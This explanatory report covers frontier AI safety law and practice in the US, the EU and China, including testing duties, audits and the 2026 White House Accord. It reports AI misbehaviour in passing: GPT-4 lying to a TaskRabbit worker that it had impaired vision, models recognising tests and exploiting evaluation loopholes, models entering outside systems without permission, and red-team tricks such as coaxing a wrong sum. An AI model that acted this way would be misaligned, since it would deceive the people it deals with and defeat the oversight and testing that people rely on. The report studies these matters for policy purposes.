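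None of these rules makes the reports easy to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 101,843 test results for 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in how developers and others report them. Readers often cannot tell what a report leaves out or trace a headline figure to its evidence. Illinois requires large developers to provide their summaries in machine-readable form, which will make them easier to collect, but companies can still run different tests. In the EU, the Commission can set common measurement methods to make documentation comparable, but the Act singles out training compute and energy use for this, not safety test results.

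### Risks from models the company keeps to itself

Developers publish a model card when they release a model, so an unreleased model normally has none. They use unreleased models internally to write code, run experiments and test other systems, sometimes long before the public gets access. One of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. New York and Illinois adopted the same duty, but developers there need the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule. All three states exempt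 the summaries from public-records requests.

An earlier version of the bill may have called for publication. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which examined the August 2025 text, labels the relevant subdivision "Internal use assessment publication". The enacted subdivision requires only that the developer send the summary to the state.

SB 53 requires companies to send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. This is the law's only reporting duty that goes clearly beyond the voluntary practice of the time. It matters because a company's most capable model is often one that it hasn't released. But the duty covers "any assessment", so a company that assessed nothing in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. The company's safety framework prevents this because it must cover internal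 use. If the framework is vague, the summaries will contain little, and no outsider will notice because they are confidential. The nearest voluntary counterpart, Anthropic's public Risk Reports, came later.

### Training data

Timnit Gebru, one of the inventors of the model card, also led *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed that every dataset come with an account of how its creators built it and what it is for. The closest law to this proposal is California's AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, a year before SB 53. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, AB 2013 required developers to post documentation by 1 January 2026 about the training data for any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 and publicly available to Californians. They must do so again before each new release or substantial modification.

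AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so it reaches far more companies than SB 53. It requires a high-level summary of the training datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law contains no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

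The EU's counterpart to AB 2013 is the public training summary, which is required for general-purpose models of any size. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* ties the summary to a recital of the AI Act that stresses transparency about text and data protected by copyright. AB 2013 also serves copyright holders, as well as people whose personal information ends up in a dataset. None of the items it lists covers how the data is distributed across groups of people, the minimum that Mitchell and colleagues wanted from a company that kept its data private.

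## Red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities

The three American state laws let developers choose the tests that their transparency reports summarise, while the European Union requires testing and China sets pass marks. An executive order also required developers to share test results with the US federal government for just under fifteen months, until President Trump revoked it.

### Finding flaws and measuring abilities

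Red teaming, a term people often use for any safety test, strictly means playing the attacker, which involves trying to make a model misbehave by whatever means work and recording how it was done. Bloomberg reported that at a public exercise in 2023, a student tried to make a chatbot get a sum wrong. At first the model would say that 9 + 10 = 21 only as an inside joke between them, but several messages later it gave 21 as the answer without qualification.

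A capability evaluation measures how well a model can do a task. To measure a model's hacking ability, testers might give it fifty deliberately flawed programs, each containing a secret line of text, and count how many secrets it extracts. They usually switch off the model's safeguards first to learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. Anthropic's uplift trial on biological weapons was a capability evaluation.

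A red team that breaks through a model's safeguards proves that a flaw exists, but one that fails proves little, since a more patient attacker might still get through. Safety frameworks depend on capability scores because they can be compared with a threshold, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to get the model to perform at its best. If a law requires only red teaming, regulators therefore won't necessarily learn whether a model is dangerous, and capability scores alone won't show them whether the safeguards hold.

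### From security work to a White House pledge

In Cold War exercises, American military planners had a "red" team play the Soviet side. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for people who break into an organisation's systems with its permission, and Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published 38,961 attacks that hired workers had made on its language models. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types the researchers tested did not. OpenAI asked more than fifty outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023.

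Red teaming was already an established practice at the leading companies by July 2023, when it became the first of the White House commitments. Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) described the commitments as meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release. The red-teaming commitment was more modest, because a company could find flaws and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge. It did list what companies should look for: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking ability, the effects of giving a model tools, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.

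A month later, leading developers opened their models to attack by the public at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, as the White House had announced in May. According to the organisers' report, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, attempting challenges such as extracting a hidden credit card number. Judges accepted about 15% of the conversations as successful attacks.

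The exercise showed that amateurs with less than an hour each could find flaws that companies had missed or left in place. It was much less useful as a measurement, because participants chose their own challenges and varied in skill, so the success rate depended on who took part as well as on the models. The organisers also concealed which company made each model, so customers could not use the results to choose between the models.

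### The federal reporting duty and its end

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave red teaming a legal definition as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (White House, 2023). Dedicated teams usually use adversarial methods to do this testing, and the flaws can include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

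The order covered companies developing, or intending to develop, what it called dual-use foundation models. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), these companies had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team testing. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. The lower threshold reflected a worry that a much smaller specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

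Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so his order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Critics objected that Congress never meant the act for the safety testing of commercial software.

At first, the order did not require anyone to run tests. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on red teaming, and until then companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These areas closely follow the July pledge but omit its societal risks. The order's definition of red teaming still covered bias, but companies did not have to report results on it. The four areas mostly call for capability evaluations, so the order used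 "red teaming" to cover those as well.

A company that had run no tests could have reported nothing. This puts the duty at step 3 on the five-step scale, except that the disclosure went to the government, not the public. NIST's final guidance might have turned the reporting duty into a duty to test, but NIST had published only drafts when the order ended.

Little is known about what the government collected. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, and the department later described a pilot survey of companies. In September 2024 it proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finalized it. The act protects such information as confidential, and the department did not publish the answers. Probably no model released before 2025 had passed the main threshold, so many of the reports may have concerned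 plans for models rather than test results.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. The reporting duty rested on a presidential order, so a new president could end it by signing another. Kolt and colleagues had hoped that mandatory reporting of safety tests would deter developers from rushing and help officials anticipate dangers. The duty ended too soon, and was carried out too secretly, for anyone outside government to judge whether it did either.

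### What the law requires now

The surviving rules differ on whether a developer must test at all, and on what it must test for.

| Rule | Must the developer test? | What for? | Who receives the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | Systemic risks | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with adequate access, time and staff | Four named risks, and others the company identifies | AI Office; a public summary only where necessary |
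| California, New York and Illinois laws | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Catastrophic risks | The public, in summary |
| China's rules for generative AI services | Yes, with minimum numbers and pass marks | Mainly illegal or harmful content | Internet regulators |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". One of the Act's annexes gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, so the first White House commitment has a fairly direct legal counterpart in Europe, at step 4. Unlike the pledge, Article 55 also requires that the testing aim to identify and mitigate risks. But few standardised protocols exist, and the article does not specify a test or a score.

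The Code of Practice says more about the conditions of a good test than about its content. Appendix 3.4, in METR's summary, calls for adequate access, information, time and resources for the evaluation team, as appropriate for the risk:

- **Access** may include the model's internal activity, the scores it gives to possible next words, its written reasoning, and a "helpful only" version with minimal safeguards, as far as security allows.
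- **Information** may include the model's specification, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), its training data and earlier test results.
- **Time** means access before release, with at least twenty business days recommended.
- **Resources** cover computing power, staff and engineering support.

These conditions address common causes of misleading test results. Testers who see only the finished product may mistake a refusal for an inability, and in three days they may not find the instructions or tools that bring out a model's full ability. Twenty business days, about four weeks, is a serious commitment when rivals release models every few months, though the word "recommended" leaves a signatory room to argue for less. A company that does not sign the Code must still test under Article 55, but has no agreed period to meet.

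Under Article 92 of the Act, the EU's AI Office may also evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the provider's information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate systemic risks. It may demand access to the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. No American regulator has a comparable power over frontier models.

California's SB 53 does not require any particular test. A large frontier developer must run the assessments it commits to in its own framework, even if they consist only of a few hours of questions written by its own staff. New York and Illinois take the same approach.

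#### China's tests came from content control

China requires more specific tests than any Western jurisdiction, but most of them don't test for dangerous capabilities. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and providers must file their models with internet regulators. Under a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. Testers sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

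The document also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. A national standard has used the same approach since November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but it gives providers the benchmark they need to satisfy regulators.

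These duties extend China's controls on online content and did not grow out of voluntary practice. China had required security assessments of internet services with influence over public opinion since 2018. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that included red teaming for severe risks only later, in December 2024. The Interim Measures exempt research and development that does not serve the public in China, so a company need not have an unreleased model assessed. The numbers are also weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because a model that refused every forbidden question could pass and still be very good at hacking once someone removed its safeguards.

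### Testing by the US government

After the revocation, federal testing of unreleased models continued under agreements with developers. NIST's US AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five.

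By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with information that no company may hold. The findings can lead to what NIST calls voluntary product improvements, but the agency does not claim any power to delay a release.

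#### Mythos and the abandoned mandatory review

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, began to consider reviewing such models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, that would have been a licensing system in which developers had to prove their models safe.

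Officials worried about cyberattacks then spent months debating those worried about holding back the industry, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also attributes the cancellation to concern that the earlier version could hurt American competitiveness.

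The May draft was probably voluntary already. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, finds two notable differences between that draft and the order Trump signed on 2 June. The signed order cuts the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, and it gives the Commerce Secretary a role. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. If BGR is right, the administration had given up on a mandatory system before the cancelled signing, and the last argument was over how long the delay should be.

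White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the signed order, sets up a process with three main steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which they can choose together with the government.

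The order rules out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. On 12 June the government barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and its sister model Fable. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that this in effect took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Eleven days later, Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) relayed a report that officials were pressing Meta to submit its models. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta was by then the only major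 American developer without an agreement and said it expected to sign soon. A company deciding whether to volunteer would have had the June restrictions in mind. No published standard governs this kind of pressure, and a developer cannot easily challenge a request it was formally free to refuse.

Officials met the order's August deadline for finishing the framework, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on it, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It excludes open models, which anyone can download.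 This is a strange gap for security, because a developer can still restrict a closed model after release but cannot recall copies of an open one.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This saves effort on versions that will change, but testing that late would miss dangers that arise earlier, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Supporters of the reviews asked Congress to make them law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the order and called for mandatory protections, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed such a law, although some bills would let the government block a release. Federal pre-release testing therefore remains at step 2.

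### The case against prescribing tests

One reason for leaving tests out of the law is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A statute that named a particular test could soon require companies to run one that no longer worked, and passing it would wrongly suggest that a model was safe.

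This is a good argument against writing a specific test into a statute, as China has nearly done with its question counts and pass marks, but a much weaker one against a duty to test. Article 55 offers one way around the problem by requiring methods that reflect the state of the art and leaving the details to a code that experts can revise. The drawback of the European approach is that a developer cannot be sure beforehand that its methods will satisfy the regulator. Even the inconclusive biology tests were useful, because without them a company would have had no prompt to add safeguards.

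The other main reason is the risk of revealing dangerous details. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could show attackers how to improve their own systems. But this is a reason to restrict who sees the results, and both Executive Order 14110 and the EU Code required disclosure to officials without requiring publication.

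Under the American framework, secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies alike. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) more specifically criticises the NSA director's dual role. The director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and do not depend on developers' money, assess the evaluation standards. The test questions would stay secret, but the NSA would no longer be the only body judging them.

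Testing can also cause harm directly, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. Capability evaluations usually run with a model's safeguards off, so requiring more of them would create more chances for a model to escape. A law that requires offensive cyber tests would therefore also need rules for containing them.

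## Independent evaluation and audits

Developers run most safety tests on their own models and decide what the results mean. Outsiders can check this work through independent evaluations, in which they test the model themselves, and independent audits. An audit checks whether the company did what the law or its own policy required, much as an accountant checks a company's books without judging the quality of its products.

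An evaluation can find behaviour that no one thought to write a rule about. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, METR tested whether the model could act on its own. In one trial, GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had kept its promises would have had nothing to report, because the company had not broken any.

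Evaluators usually see only the model, so they can't tell whether the company skipped a test it had promised, overruled its safety staff or left the weights badly guarded. An auditor with access to the company's records can, but an audit checks only whether the company followed the rules it is audited against. A company that keeps every promise in a weak framework will therefore pass.

### From outside testing to audits in California

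SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. A new state board would have set auditing standards, and the Attorney General could have asked for unredacted records. Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. The passages of his veto message that the committee quotes do not mention audits.

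The working group that Newsom then appointed argued for outside checks in a June 2025 report. Developers know the most about their models, the group argued, but they cannot fully understand the risks alone. Thousands of outsiders could test a model, and they would have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff and no commercial ties to the company. The group compared AI with the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harms, and argued that stronger outside assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage. It also gave companies a reason to accept checks, since a developer that could show verified compliance might face less liability.

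On 16 July 2025 the committee amended SB 53 to require a yearly outside audit of whether each developer had followed its own safety protocol. The working group had mainly described outsiders testing models. The audits would start in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said developers would write and publish their own protocols "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee passed the bill unanimously.

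The July text would also have required developers to disclose much more about outside testing. A developer would have had to publish how much access it gave evaluators before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and whether it had limited their work or what they could tell the public and officials. The final law requires only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A reader of a transparency report may therefore be unable to tell a three-day test under a confidentiality agreement from a month of unrestricted work.

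#### Why California dropped the audit

Legislators removed the audit from SB 53 in amendments dated 5 September 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Technology firms had argued that audits were too burdensome, according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*. OpenAI had complained more generally that regulation would stifle innovation, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said this complaint looked weaker without the audits.

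The committee still listed all five trade groups as opponents on 11 September, after the cut, although it warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments, so its support doesn't show whether it would have accepted audits. The hearing on the new text left little time to argue for restoring them. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript, records that each side had two witnesses with two minutes each.

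Cost was a weak objection to audits for companies with more than $500 million in revenue and more than four years to prepare. The stronger objections were that auditors had no settled standards to work from, that many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit a developer have worked for one, and that letting outsiders read unredacted security documents is itself risky. The 2030 start date partly addressed the first two, and rules on how auditors handle documents could have addressed the third.

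### The same duty in other bills

According to CSIS, an early version of New York's RAISE Act also required an audit, but the requirement met fierce opposition and the signed text left it out. California's committee wrote in July 2025 that the bill New York's legislature had just passed still contained the requirement. However, the committee's analysis links to the bill's "A" version, and the legislature passed a later one, so the requirement had probably been removed before the vote. The final law, like California's, requires only disclosure.

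| Text | What outsiders would check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Compliance with the bill | Newsom vetoed it |
| Illinois HB 3506 (February 2025) | Compliance with the company's own safety protocol, every year | Legislature passed SB 315 instead |
| New York RAISE Act, early version (2025) | Compliance with the bill | Legislators removed the audit |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version | Compliance with the company's own protocol, every year from 2030 | Legislators removed the audit |
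| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | The model itself | Applies to companies that sign, with two exemptions |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Nothing required; the company discloses any outside assessment | Pending in June 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Outside assessment required | Pending in June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Compliance with the framework and transparency duties, every year from 2028 | Enacted |

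CSIS expects that Michigan's legislators may drop the duty as well, since that bill is still far from final approval.

### Europe's outside tests and their exemptions

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but lets providers do the evaluations themselves. Companies that sign the Code of Practice should go further and bring in independent external evaluators for each new model, and at least every six months afterwards for their most capable ones. They should give these evaluators the same kind of access, information and time as their own testers.

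A signatory can skip the outside evaluators if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find adequately qualified evaluators. CSIS reports heated debate over even this reduced version. Companies said it exceeded what the Act required, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

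The exemptions let companies do some of the evaluation themselves. It is sensible to exempt a small update from a full outside evaluation, but the company itself first decides that the new model is as safe as the old one, which is a large part of what outside evaluators would have checked. The other exemption exists because qualified evaluators are scarce, and it should matter less as more people enter the field. A provider that declines the Code has no duty to use outside evaluators, so the practice is at step 2 of the five-step scale in Europe.

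Under Europe's Code, evaluators test a model, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company has kept its promises, and neither is required to do both. CSIS nonetheless treats Europe's evaluations and the American audits as one obligation. It suggests that some state legislators may be more willing than European policymakers to explore strict rules.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which Representative Daniel Didech introduced in February 2025, would have required developers to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" every year. Didech later sponsored SB 315 in the House, and leaders of both parties co-sponsored it. According to LegiScan, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026, and the House passed the final version 16 days later. In California, by contrast, opponents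 had seven weeks between the committee's amendment and the one that removed the audit.

At the signing, Didech compared the law with the safeguards governments built around cars, electricity and air travel "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe", the Daily Herald reported. Levi and colleagues say Illinois goes significantly further than the other two states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also describes a shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

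#### Who the auditor may be

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result.

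The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Only a few companies are large enough to need this audit, so a firm that specialises in it could depend on two or three clients and have reason to please them. The statute does not define "financial interest", and it is unclear whether the phrase stops an auditor from also selling advice to the company it audits. Federal law bars the auditors of listed companies from selling them many kinds of consulting, but SB 315 does not list any prohibited services. The penalty clause does not cover auditors, so a careless one risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but no fine under this act.

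#### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks and transparency;
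- any material departures, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given the senior staff responsible enough authority;
- the people who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the firm manages such conflicts;
- the methods and the kinds of information that the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

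The developer then has 30 days to put a summary and a redacted copy online, and must also send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may make the same kinds of redactions as in its framework. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The Illinois act lets state officials request the audit report, but only in redacted form. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting California's Attorney General request unredacted records. The Illinois act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, although it gives officials no way to obtain one. The Illinois Attorney General could probably demand the unredacted report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the redactions might conceal them.

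#### Why it checks procedure and not safety

A developer might commit in its framework to running an uplift trial on biological weapons before every major release, and to adding safeguards if the score passes a stated level. The auditor would look for records that the trial took place before the release, compare the score with the level, confirm that staff switched on any safeguards required, and check that the transparency report described all this accurately. The act does not require the auditor to repeat the trial, or to assess whether the test was good or the level too high. If the framework allowed an easy written quiz instead, and the company used one, the audit would find no violation.

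The audit does address some matters of substance. The section it covers forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can hardly check such statements without examining the evidence behind them. The review of internal controls could reveal that executives routinely overrule the safety team. An auditor would also have to form an opinion on disputes such as the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. In California, such a dispute leads to no legal action unless the Attorney General takes it up.

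A compliance audit is useful where a company's safety framework makes specific promises, because outsiders otherwise have almost no way to find out whether the company kept them. But the public may mistake a clean audit for proof that the model is safe, and auditing gives companies more reason to make vague promises, which make an audit easier to pass.

The section of the Illinois act that the auditor must check does not cover incident reports, although the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The act is stricter about federal rules. A developer may follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the act only if that document requires independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. California's equivalent provision has no such condition.

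### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators argued over audits, two developers agreed to give outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

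OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Illinois audit | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the company followed the framework and transparency rules | The company's work, with access like an employee's | Whatever scope each assessor has agreed |
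| Can the company stop publication? | No; it must publish within 30 days | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, security, and material that other laws protect | Narrow ones | Confidential information |
| Legal force | Duty, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Agreement | Agreement |

On paper, Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more access than Illinois gives an auditor. Staff with access like an employee's can notice problems as they arise, not just in a yearly check of records. The arrangement also goes well beyond the terms of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI keeps more control under its terms, because it agrees the scope and can redact anything confidential, which is a broad category inside an AI company.

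Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR, by contrast, is a nonprofit with no legal power over Anthropic, and no law obliges the company to renew the arrangement after an embarrassing report. The access is a voluntary commitment, at step 2 on the scale. METR also now works inside both companies, so a good deal of the outside scrutiny of frontier AI depends on one organisation.

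### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord of September 2026, a two-page document also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the White House commitments of 2023, are not on the list.

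The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
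3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that oversees the other three, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The words about hacking were a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

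Under the third layer, a company may hire either an auditor or an evaluator, which blurs the line between them. Their task is more ambitious than the Illinois audit. A control can follow the written procedure perfectly and still fail to stop a model from escaping, and under the accord the outsider should notice. But the companies will also meet regularly under the accord to work out common safety standards, so they will have a large say in what counts as a working control. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but her question is fair.

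Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it creates no legal duty and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and would be the natural agency to pursue a company for breaking a public promise.

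#### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies and the White House's Super Intelligence Force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal safety team; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
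| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls; aim to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that no date requires the auditors to finish their work, and the board meeting is only an aim. Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

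#### A step toward law, or a substitute for it?

The accord states that codifying its measures may eventually make sense, and the companies committed to them in the meantime. Zuckerberg called the accord a start and told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do." Earlier pledges also suggest that legislation could follow, since the companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks had to do so by law in California less than two years later. California's committee put off its audit until 2030 because there were too few auditors. If six large developers hire auditors now, legislators elsewhere will find it harder to argue that nobody is ready.

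The other reading is that the White House offered the accord to avoid legislating. Trump has resisted new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes a federal law and Congress remains deadlocked. Some supporters like it for that reason. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step and a path toward self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the harm.

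The second reading fits the evidence better for the federal government. The president who brokered the accord opposes turning it into law, and the December meeting produced dates but no proposal to Congress. The companies' intentions are harder to judge and may not matter much, because state legislators have written voluntary practices into law without asking whether the signatories wanted it.

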